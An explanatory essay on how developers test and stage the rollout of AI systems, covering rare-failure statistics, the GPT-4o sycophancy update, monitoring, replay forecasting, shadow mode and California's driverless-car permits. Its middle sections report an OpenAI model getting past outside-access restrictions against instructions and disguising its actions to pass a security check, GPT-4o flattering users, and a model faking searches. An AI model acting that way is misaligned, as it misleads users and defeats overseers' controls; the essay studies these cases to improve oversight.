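The tasks also have to be independent. Suppose 100 customers contribute 3,000 tasks each, and a fault depends entirely on how a customer has set up its database. Repeating tasks on the same databases adds almost no information, so the developer has in effect observed only 100 cases. That can only show that fewer than about 3% of customers have the dangerous set-up.

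Road deaths are an extreme example of how long a clean record must be to show that failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the total needed. Reaching 275 million miles would be enough only if there had been no deaths and, strictly, only if the software had stayed the same.

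Estimating the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reaching that precision would require about 96 deaths. Developers therefore can't establish this kind of safety by test-driving before release. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any could show that their rates are acceptable. A rollout can measure these rates more easily, but a system with fewer minor crashes does not necessarily have fewer deaths.

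### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A developer can get more information from each test by repeating it, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request will get a harmful answer. This estimate is informative even if every answer the model has given was safe.

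Most of the risk comes from the few requests most likely to produce a harmful output. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of harmful output that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by about the same fraction. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extended it to larger values of *n*.

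Suppose the riskiest request in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 gets one 0.1% of the time. In natural logarithms, −log *Q* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in requests, the forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 test requests.

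The forecasts were often useful but imprecise. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, their method underestimated the risk of the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a release look safer than it is.

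The main calculation assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. The paper notes that data from a beta test can partly correct for a difference between them, but not for changes over time. The misuse tests covered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. For the coding agent, this method could help forecast the results of a million tasks like the first 1,000, but not what would happen if the developer gave the agent a new permission.

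### New users, permissions and versions

A developer can choose its first users at random, or it can choose the people least likely to come to harm. Random selection gives a fair estimate for the whole customer base, but it may expose a small clinic with no backups in the first week. If the developer starts with volunteers who have good backups and experienced engineers, fewer people get hurt, but the results are less representative of everyone else.

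Suppose the agent proposes a destructive command once in 1,000 tasks, whoever is using it. Experienced engineers stop 99% of these commands, so they lose a table once in 100,000 tasks. Novices stop only half and lose a table once in 2,000 tasks. Over 300,000 tasks, the engineers would lose about three tables and the novices about 150. Most of the safety in the first group would come from the engineers, since both groups use the same software.

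The effects of new permissions are even harder to predict from earlier stages, because a record of read-only tasks includes no deletions. If a rollout adds customers and permissions at the same time, it is also hard to tell which change caused a failure.

Safety can also vary by city, so a good average over the first cities does not guarantee a good result in the next. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers, though chance may account for some of the difference if Waymo had driven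 relatively few miles there.

Developers that train on rollout data also change the system while measuring it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves a guarantee for organisations that delegate work to AI and send some of it to human experts. The organisation tries several rules for deciding which work goes to a person, has experts evaluate the results of a pilot, and picks one. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, that rule will meet the organisation's quality standard, and the proof does not assume a particular model of how the AI behaves. But the guarantee requires the organisation to keep that rule fixed during deployment. A developer that uses the pilot to train a new version of the AI would presumably need a new pilot.

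Frequent updates can make it impossible to collect a long enough record. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. If a developer's customers did 1,000 live-database tasks a day, each version would do about 200 tasks before it was replaced, and the bound after a clean record would be 1.5%. Reaching 300,000 tasks would take 300 days without an update. Successive versions are similar, so the developer can learn something from the older ones, but the formula doesn't account for this similarity.

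### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had gone through a rollout much like the one described above.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, as in the live-training cases.

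OpenAI then tested the combined model. The results of automated behaviour tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, while the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

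The full release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days could expose a great many people.

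More test users would not have helped much, because a larger sample would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version. If OpenAI had used Li and colleagues' method, it would have recorded the harm as a benefit, and the algorithm would have expanded the rollout as fast as the method allows.

The A/B test also was not an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of rating it used in the test. If ratings reward flattery, training on them makes the model flatter users more, and the model then scores better on a test based on those ratings. A developer that trains on one feedback signal needs to test with another, such as experts' judgement or what happens to users weeks later. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

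OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour such as deception or a flawed personality as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra early testing stage for volunteers in some cases. Volunteers might be better at describing what bothers them, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably differ from people who rely on it for personal advice. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many users now relied on its chatbot for such advice.

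### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a rollout from the same year that went better. The model was general-purpose, could work alone for very long periods, and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first allowed only limited internal use, under monitoring.

The model took actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the model followed the task's public instructions, which called for a submission to a public website. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then submitted its work. In another case,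 an automated security check blocked the model, which then disguised part of what it was doing to get through. It wrote that this was its purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. The model had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained it to remember them better. OpenAI also built a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions, since individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

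Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then allowed limited internal use again and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards partly around the incidents it used to test them, so they may work less well against new kinds of behaviour. The post also omits how many tasks the model completed, which is needed to put an upper bound on the failure rate.

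This rollout differed from the one in April 2025 in several ways. A small number of staff used the model, rather than hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI checked the records for unwanted actions instead of relying on user satisfaction. The failures were easy to recognise once someone saw them, whereas a single flattering answer can look like good service. The long-running model also failed often enough for the problem to show up in a small rollout. A model that did the same thing once in a million tasks might have passed this stage.

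Even limited internal use affected outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the project had already seen the method and used it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. This leak gave others a useful idea, but closing the page would have been just as late if the leak had exposed a customer's password.

### The argument over iterative deployment

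OpenAI calls its policy of learning by release "iterative deployment". The most detailed early defence of the policy is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022). OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to a small group of outside developers in 2020, expecting political disinformation to be the main danger. It later stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

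OpenAI also corrected one of its safeguards after seeing the model in use. It had limited the length of the model's answers because it was worried about long pieces of propaganda, but a pilot with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. This would have been hard to learn in a laboratory, because it depended on what people with bad intentions wanted.

OpenAI initially withheld its 2019 model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. In its 2025 statement on safety, the company presented this as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to advance in a sudden jump, and contrasted it with iterative deployment. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, criticised this account and replied that the release of GPT-2 had been iterative deployment.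 He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

Brundage praised most of the statement and did not object to learning from use, but complained that OpenAI seemed to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding back: "otherwise, just keep shipping". The disagreement is about what a developer should do when it has little evidence either way, as is usual early in a rollout.

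Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a fault that destroys a table once in 100,000 tasks, and a 50% chance that it has no such fault. After 10,000 clean tasks, the probability of the fault would still be about 47.5%. A developer that expands the rollout unless it has seen harm would expand at this point, while one that requires evidence of safety would wait. After 300,000 clean tasks, the probability would be about 5%. But the developer can only collect that evidence by continuing to use the agent, so it never could if it had to prove safety before any release. A reasonable rule would allow small stages on weak evidence and require stronger evidence as the possible damage grows.

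Other critics questioned whether OpenAI's systems suit the approach. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. The long-running model supports this point, because its persistence was new and tests designed for models that worked for shorter periods missed the consequences. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

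OpenAI draws a different lesson from the long-running model, arguing in its 2026 account that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers need limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. The episode is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence for releasing a model widely in order to learn, because OpenAI found these problems without giving customers access. Chaudhry's criticism applies much less to a trial with a company's own staff, although such a trial can't reveal everything customers would do.

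### Who can stop a rollout

OpenAI made all the important decisions in both cases. It launched and withdrew the GPT-4o update, and it paused the long-running model and restored access. The expert testers in 2025 could raise doubts but could not block the launch. OpenAI has promised to take such doubts more seriously, but it still decides what to do about them.

A developer that wants the next stage's data has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. After two clean weeks of the coding agent's rollout, holding it at 5% would produce 50,000 trajectories in the third week, while expanding to 25% would produce 250,000. The extra records would improve the next version and help reveal rare failures, so the developer would be partly right to describe expansion as a safety measure.

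A limit fixed before the rollout starts makes this harder. Li and colleagues' budget is such a limit, but the developer chooses its size and what counts towards it. The paper describes the harm to avoid as a negative business impact, which need not include losses to outsiders. An extended version of the method accepts other definitions of harm, including the worst result across several measures, so the developer decides whether to count those losses.

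A written limit also does not stop a developer from trying again. Suppose a test rejects a harmful update 95% of the time. If a developer tests ten different candidates, all harmful, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. With 30 candidates, it is about 79%. GitHub produces dozens of candidate models a month, though its separate checks reduce this risk. A developer that reports only the successful test doesn't show how many others failed, so anyone reviewing a rollout also needs to know about the rejected versions.

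Reviewers might also be able to infer how much risk a developer was willing to take. Li and colleagues examined a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had chosen the size of each stage without a formal budget. The LinkedIn schedule roughly matched one that the algorithm produced for a particular budget and tolerance. The match is only suggestive, because privacy restrictions meant the researchers had to simulate individual users from group averages. But a reviewer who had the size and results of each stage could use the same approach to check whether a developer had expanded faster than its stated limits allowed.

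Customers can stop using a system, but each sees only its own failures. A company that loses one table cannot tell whether it was unlucky or the agent has a common fault. The developer can see the failures of all its customers, but it also gains from keeping the system in use. An outside monitor with the same records and no use for the training data would not have this conflict of interest. In some industries, a regulator can play that role.

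A company can separate the power to stop a rollout from the power to expand it. The developer of the coding agent could let the security team, the database engineers or a representative of the pilot customers halt the rollout alone, but require all three to agree before it grows. This would cause some unnecessary delays. A false alarm at the 5% stage might lose the company a week of sales and 250,000 trajectories, so managers would have a reason to overrule whoever raised it unless they had agreed in advance that they cannot.

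## Collecting data without letting the system act

Even in a careful rollout, the system acts on real people's affairs at every stage. A developer can collect some kinds of data without letting it do so, by running the system silently alongside a person, testing it on old records, simulating its users and tools, or letting it work on a copy. The developer can also require a person to approve each action. Most of these methods miss at least some of the consequences of the system's own actions, which is the data a developer lacks in untested conditions.

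### Shadow mode and the untaken manoeuvre

In shadow mode, a developer runs a system on live inputs and records its decisions without carrying them out. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) described Tesla's version, in which the car computed what Autopilot would have done, even when Autopilot was off, and compared it with what the driver did. Tesla was then collecting data from 425,000 customers' cars and said it could test software this way over many millions of miles a day.

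Suppose one of these cars is behind a slow truck on a two-lane road. The driver stays behind the truck, but the software would have overtaken it. The log contains the camera images, the software's planned path and the driver's braking. Because the car never overtook, nobody knows whether an oncoming car would have had to swerve. The software put nobody at risk, but the developer has learned only that the planned path differed from the driver's, and the driver may have been too cautious.

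Silent running works much better for predictions than for actions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at a children's hospital where a model predicted how long each patient would stay. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions. Every prediction could eventually be checked, and none could have influenced treatment. A shadow log can similarly show whether a car's software noticed a pedestrian or foresaw that another car would cut in. Hospitals have no standard way to run such trials, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, so results from different hospitals may be hard to compare.

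Some developers use world models, which generate video of what might happen next, to predict what would have happened if the car had made a different manoeuvre. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual method fails. The model receives the video up to the moment of choice and the alternative action, but not the video of what happened afterwards. If a red car later came out of a side street, the input contains no sign of it, and the model may generate a convincing video of an empty road.

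To measure this, Zhang and colleagues used a driving simulator, where they could replay the same scene with a different action. The predictions of two world models did not match the replays. They came much closer when the researchers moved the recorded scenery into the new camera view and let the model fill in only what was missing. But the researchers tested only about the first second after the change, before other drivers would have time to react. Overtaking takes longer, and its safety depends on what the oncoming driver does.

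### How small errors compound

A shadow log also hides the effects of repeated mistakes. The driver keeps the car on a sensible path, so the software never faces the situations its own earlier errors would have led to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much this can matter when a system learns by copying an expert's logs.

Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost. In the situations the expert encounters, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability *ε*. Then

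*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost could be as high as 10. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because a wrong action may take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it may then go wrong at every later step. The learner has about a 10% chance of making such a mistake during the task, and on average about 50 steps would remain after it. The expected extra cost is therefore about 5, half the bound.

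Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a better bound for a learner that does well in the situations it reaches itself:

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uTε*.

Here *ε* is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If *u* is 1, the same numbers give an extra cost of at most 0.1. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to train such a learner. The learner first trains on records of the expert's actions, then acts in rounds. After each round, the expert labels the situations the learner reached with the actions the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the bound holds except for an error term that further rounds reduce.

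The improvement depends on an expert being available to label the new situations, the learner being able to achieve a low error rate in them, and the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. A good driver can steer back into the lane after one bad steering command. But if a coding agent deletes the only copy of a database in its first step, every later step may fail too, so *u* could be 100 and the bound would be 10 again.

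DAgger also requires the learner to act. When a driver using FSD takes over from the software, Tesla gets something similar to DAgger's labels, because the software got the car into the situation and the driver shows how to get out of it. Shadow mode produces no such records, so Tesla has a technical reason to prefer miles with FSD engaged.

Later theory weakens the case for letting the learner act. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that copying logs can also achieve linear growth. The result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that can represent the expert's rule exactly, uses one rule throughout the task, and is trained with a particular measure of error, the logarithmic loss. Under these conditions, no method that lets the learner act can do better without further assumptions. But when experts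 vary their choices, as drivers and programmers do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that language agents' trajectories drifted further from those of the experts they had learned from as a task went on. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small coding models using a version of DAgger with a larger model as the expert. The models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test of software repairs, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative. That alternative also trained on situations the learner's own actions had led to, so the gains do not measure the benefit of acting over copying. The models practiced only in test environments, where a bad edit could not harm a customer.

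### Scoring a system against old logs

Importance weighting cannot assess actions the old system never took. Driving researchers also use logs to score the path that the software would have chosen. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with results from a simulator in which the software drove the car and its actions affected what happened next.

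The traditional score, the distance between the software's path and the human driver's, had no reliable relation to how well seven systems drove in the simulator. A newer score, NAVSIM, is based on whether a car following the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. Its ranking of eight systems had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which scores planned paths in a related way, also found strong agreement with a simulator.

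These results are less reassuring about safety than they look. The progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with driving performance, but the collision-avoidance score had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored at least 97.8% on it. The system with the best collision-avoidance score came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator, which penalised it for driving too slowly. The sample of eight systems is also very small, and none of the tests took place on a real road. A good score on logged data can help a developer choose between systems, but it is weak evidence about rare crashes.

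### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts made from old logs with the model's behaviour after release. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply, which no user received. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast, and after release the researchers measured the real rate in the same way.

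OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15 or 6.7. Across several releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content, such as sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

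Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours than a simple guess that nothing would change. The largest errors arose mainly because the test environment did not reproduce the real one accurately. With a perfect reproduction, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the error.

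Replay also made it harder for models to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional evaluations. This removes one reason for a model to behave differently after release.

Replay can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happened once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million would have about a 10% chance of including one. Replay also stops after one reply, so it does not record how the user would have responded. Simulating longer conversations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary tests, but a developer that wants user feedback for training would still not get it from replay.

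Replay has the same coverage gaps as the old logs, so it provides little evidence about a permission that no earlier model had. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that forecasts would remain accurate after a large change in what a model can do. The ChatGPT data also excluded business customers and anyone who had opted out of training.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of replay, based on public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Researchers without access to a company's logs could therefore roughly check its forecasts for a chatbot, though Williams and colleagues have not tested this for agents.

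### Simulated tools and users

An agent is harder to replay because its next step depends on what its tools return. If the candidate runs a command that the old model never ran, the log contains no result for it. Running the command on the live system would risk the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI staff.

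At first, the invented responses were easy to spot. A judge model asked which of two runs was real chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original trajectory, past tool responses, a copy of the code from the time of the task and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past tasks this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. Even so, a realistic invented reply to a delete command can still be wrong about what the command would have destroyed.

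Cursor considers users harder to simulate than computers, and a test on a live-streaming platform suggests how far simulated users still are from real ones. *LiveSim* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to imitate viewers, who could take actions such as commenting, sending a gift or following the streamer. After each wrong prediction, the model revised its description of the viewer. The better of the two models tested predicted a viewer's exact next action 51.9% of the time, compared with 15.2% for random choices. It was more accurate, at 80.6%, in predicting whether a viewer would go on to risky steps such as private messaging.

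The share of actions a simulator matches exactly can be misleading. One simpler simulator matched 57.0% of actions but was much worse at identifying the viewers who took the risky steps. Xu and colleagues also replaced each simulated action with the viewer's real one before the next prediction, so errors could not compound as they would in a full simulation. They left out people with no history on the platform. For a new product or permission, nobody has a history, so the developer has to guess how people will behave.

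A developer can run simulated users through millions of dangerous situations without harming anyone. This helps find faults that do not depend on exactly how people behave. But an agent that trains on simulated users learns what works on them, and its developer still needs some real use to find out where real users differ.

### Human approval before each action

Requiring approval lets the system take real actions, but only those a reviewer accepts. The developer records each proposal, the reviewer's decision and, for approved actions, what happened next. Shadow mode cannot provide these real outcomes, but the records still don't show what the refused actions would have done.

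Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 changes to live databases, of which 50 would destroy data. Reviewers refuse 500, including 40 of the destructive ones. The other ten go ahead and destroy data. The developer has results for 9,500 changes, but without further testing it cannot tell which 40 of the 500 refusals prevented data loss and which 460 only delayed useful work. If the developer treats every refusal as a failure, it may train the agent to avoid harmless changes.

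A high approval rate does not show that an agent is reliable either. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that clinicians who usually agree with a model may be relying on it appropriately or too much. It also warns of feedback loops. If a model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the prediction can look wrong in the record. Where it is ethical, a developer can separate these explanations by randomly assigning cases to be handled with or without the AI and comparing the outcomes.

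Approval therefore protects people only to the extent that the reviewer can recognise danger and keeps paying attention. It also protects customers better than outsiders, because a reviewer who works for the customer may not notice or care about harm to others.

### Acting on a reversible copy

A developer could find out which refusals mattered by running the refused commands on a copy of the database. An agent working on a copy can make mistakes, see their consequences and try to recover, so its trajectories contain the kind of experience that DAgger needs. The developer can discard the copy after each attempt, and the agent can try the same task many times, as in a simulation.

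The copy has to include everything that affects the result. A copied database might contain ten years of real orders, but it would not reproduce the staff who edit orders while the agent works or the payment service that charges a card when an order changes. Restoring the copy would not undo an email or a payment, so the developer has to block or imitate outside services, and an imitation may behave differently from the real service.

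The copy also has to stay isolated from the outside world. OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions on outside access, so a developer should not rely only on telling the agent to stay inside the copy. The developer can also keep live passwords out of the copy and block network connections in a way the agent can't change. Even then, the people whose orders are in the copy lose some privacy, and a leak would harm them as much as a leak from the original.

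A company can also let a person inspect the finished copy before applying the changes to the live system. The reviewer can then see that a table is missing instead of predicting it from a command. But neither the copy nor the command would reveal harm that appears months later, and the live database may have changed since the copy was made.

### Frozen weights and a growing memory

Developers can also let a system act but keep its weights fixed during use. *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this with robots whose main model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each step, the system looks up a similar moment from an earlier run, and a small, separately trained network uses it to adjust the movement the main model chose. The system adds a record of each successful run to its memory, but neither network's weights change during deployment.

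Adding memories keeps behaviour more stable than changing shared weights, because a changed weight can affect every task, while a new memory matters only when the system retrieves it. The adjustments are also small, so the robot mostly keeps the main model's behaviour. On four real-world tasks, the average success rate rose from 25.8% to 70.2% with the larger of two memories. A method that updated the main model's weights during use reached only 26.2%, and its success rate on the hardest task fell from 5.3% to zero. Another method that changed the weights reached 39.5%, so such updates are not always harmful.

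The robot still acts throughout. Even with the larger memory, it failed in about three in ten attempts, and in a home some of those failures might break something or hurt someone. During deployment the memory keeps only successful runs, so the system does not learn from its failures. Like Tablan and colleagues' customer-service agent, the system can also change its behaviour between safety tests as its memory grows. A developer could freeze the memory as well, but the system would then stop improving and would still expose people to its mistakes.

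### The designs compared

The table lists people exposed to the system's actions or to a loss of privacy during data collection. Releasing the resulting system exposes more people under every design.

| Design | Data gained | People still exposed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Real situations, the system's choice and the person's choice | Nobody to the system's actions; people in the recordings lose some privacy | Results of untaken actions, and the system's own compounding errors |
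| Copying or scoring against old logs | Expert behaviour and comparisons between systems | Nobody new, apart from the privacy of people in the logs | Actions and conditions missing from the logs |
| Replay of conversations | Forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave | Nobody to the new model's replies; users whose conversations the developer reuses | Users' reactions, very rare failures and new permissions |
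| Simulated tools and users | Many attempts, including dangerous ones | Nobody to the system's actions | Differences between the simulation and reality |
| Human approval | Real results of approved actions, and reasons for refusal if reviewers give them | Customers and outsiders, when a reviewer misses a danger | Results of refused actions |
| Reversible copy | Results of the system's own actions, including its mistakes | People whose data is in the copy, and outsiders if the barrier fails | Live users, outside services and delayed harm |
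| Frozen weights with a growing memory | Real trajectories and their results | Everyone the system's actions can affect | Safety in new conditions and with later memories |

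## Rules that separate testing from ordinary use

Shadow logs, simulators and copies let a developer expose fewer people to a system, but some data comes only from letting the system act in real conditions. Governments have therefore written rules about who may run such tests and on what terms. Other rules and proposals reduce what developers gain from the data, make them pay for harm or limit how fast they can expand.

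### Permits to test and permits to deploy

California requires separate permits to test a driverless car and to deploy one. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules the agency adopted in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

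California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows only the employees, contractors or designees of a company testing autonomous vehicles to operate its test cars, and requires safety drivers to have training and a good driving record. Before using public roads, the company must test the cars in controlled conditions that imitate each operational design domain as closely as practicable. Members of the public may ride in a test car, but the company cannot accept any payment for the ride.

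Because of the ban on fares, the company can test to collect data but not to earn revenue. Each test mile costs it money, so it has reason to drive only as many miles as the data is worth. Under a similar rule, the coding agent's developer could try live-database access with volunteers but couldn't sell it.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the test miles to come from throughout the domain in which the company intends to operate. To change the terms of its permit, a company generally has to drive another 25,000 test miles. It must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. The NTSB asked Tesla for much the same limit on Autopilot in 2017.

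Meeting the mileage requirement is, by itself, weak evidence that a car is safe. In the four-city comparison with Waymo, human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with that crash rate would have about an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, and a car five times as dangerous would still have a 36% chance. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case, which the company writes, although the DMV can ask outside experts to help review it.

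In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it continue testing with safety drivers. Under the new rules, the DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. The rules may not last in their present form. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters union sued to have them repealed days before Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test trucks.

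### How driver assistance avoids the permit

California's permit system covers Level 3 automation and above. State law excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", a passage that Tesla (2025) quoted to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Tesla can therefore sell FSD to customers who have no special training, while a company testing an autonomous car must put a trained safety driver behind the wheel and cannot charge passengers.

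Tesla also sells rides in California. In ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, regulators said that Tesla's charter permit allows it to carry paying passengers in a non-autonomous car with a human driver. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) noted that limousine companies hold the same kind of permit. By late 2025, Tesla had given over 40,000 rides, almost all with FSD engaged for at least part of the trip.

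Calling Tesla's FSD software a "beta" would not change its legal status, because the definition depends on what the car can do or what its maker designed it to do. FSD stays outside the permit system because it needs human supervision. When the DMV classifies a car, it can consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. The agency could perhaps argue that FSD belongs in the permit system because Tesla is openly working towards unsupervised driving.

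So far, the California DMV's enforcement supports Tesla's claim that it needs no testing permit for FSD, because the DMV found that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* treats the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" as false advertising for that reason. The case was about what Tesla told its customers, and according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, Tesla avoided a suspension by changing its practices.

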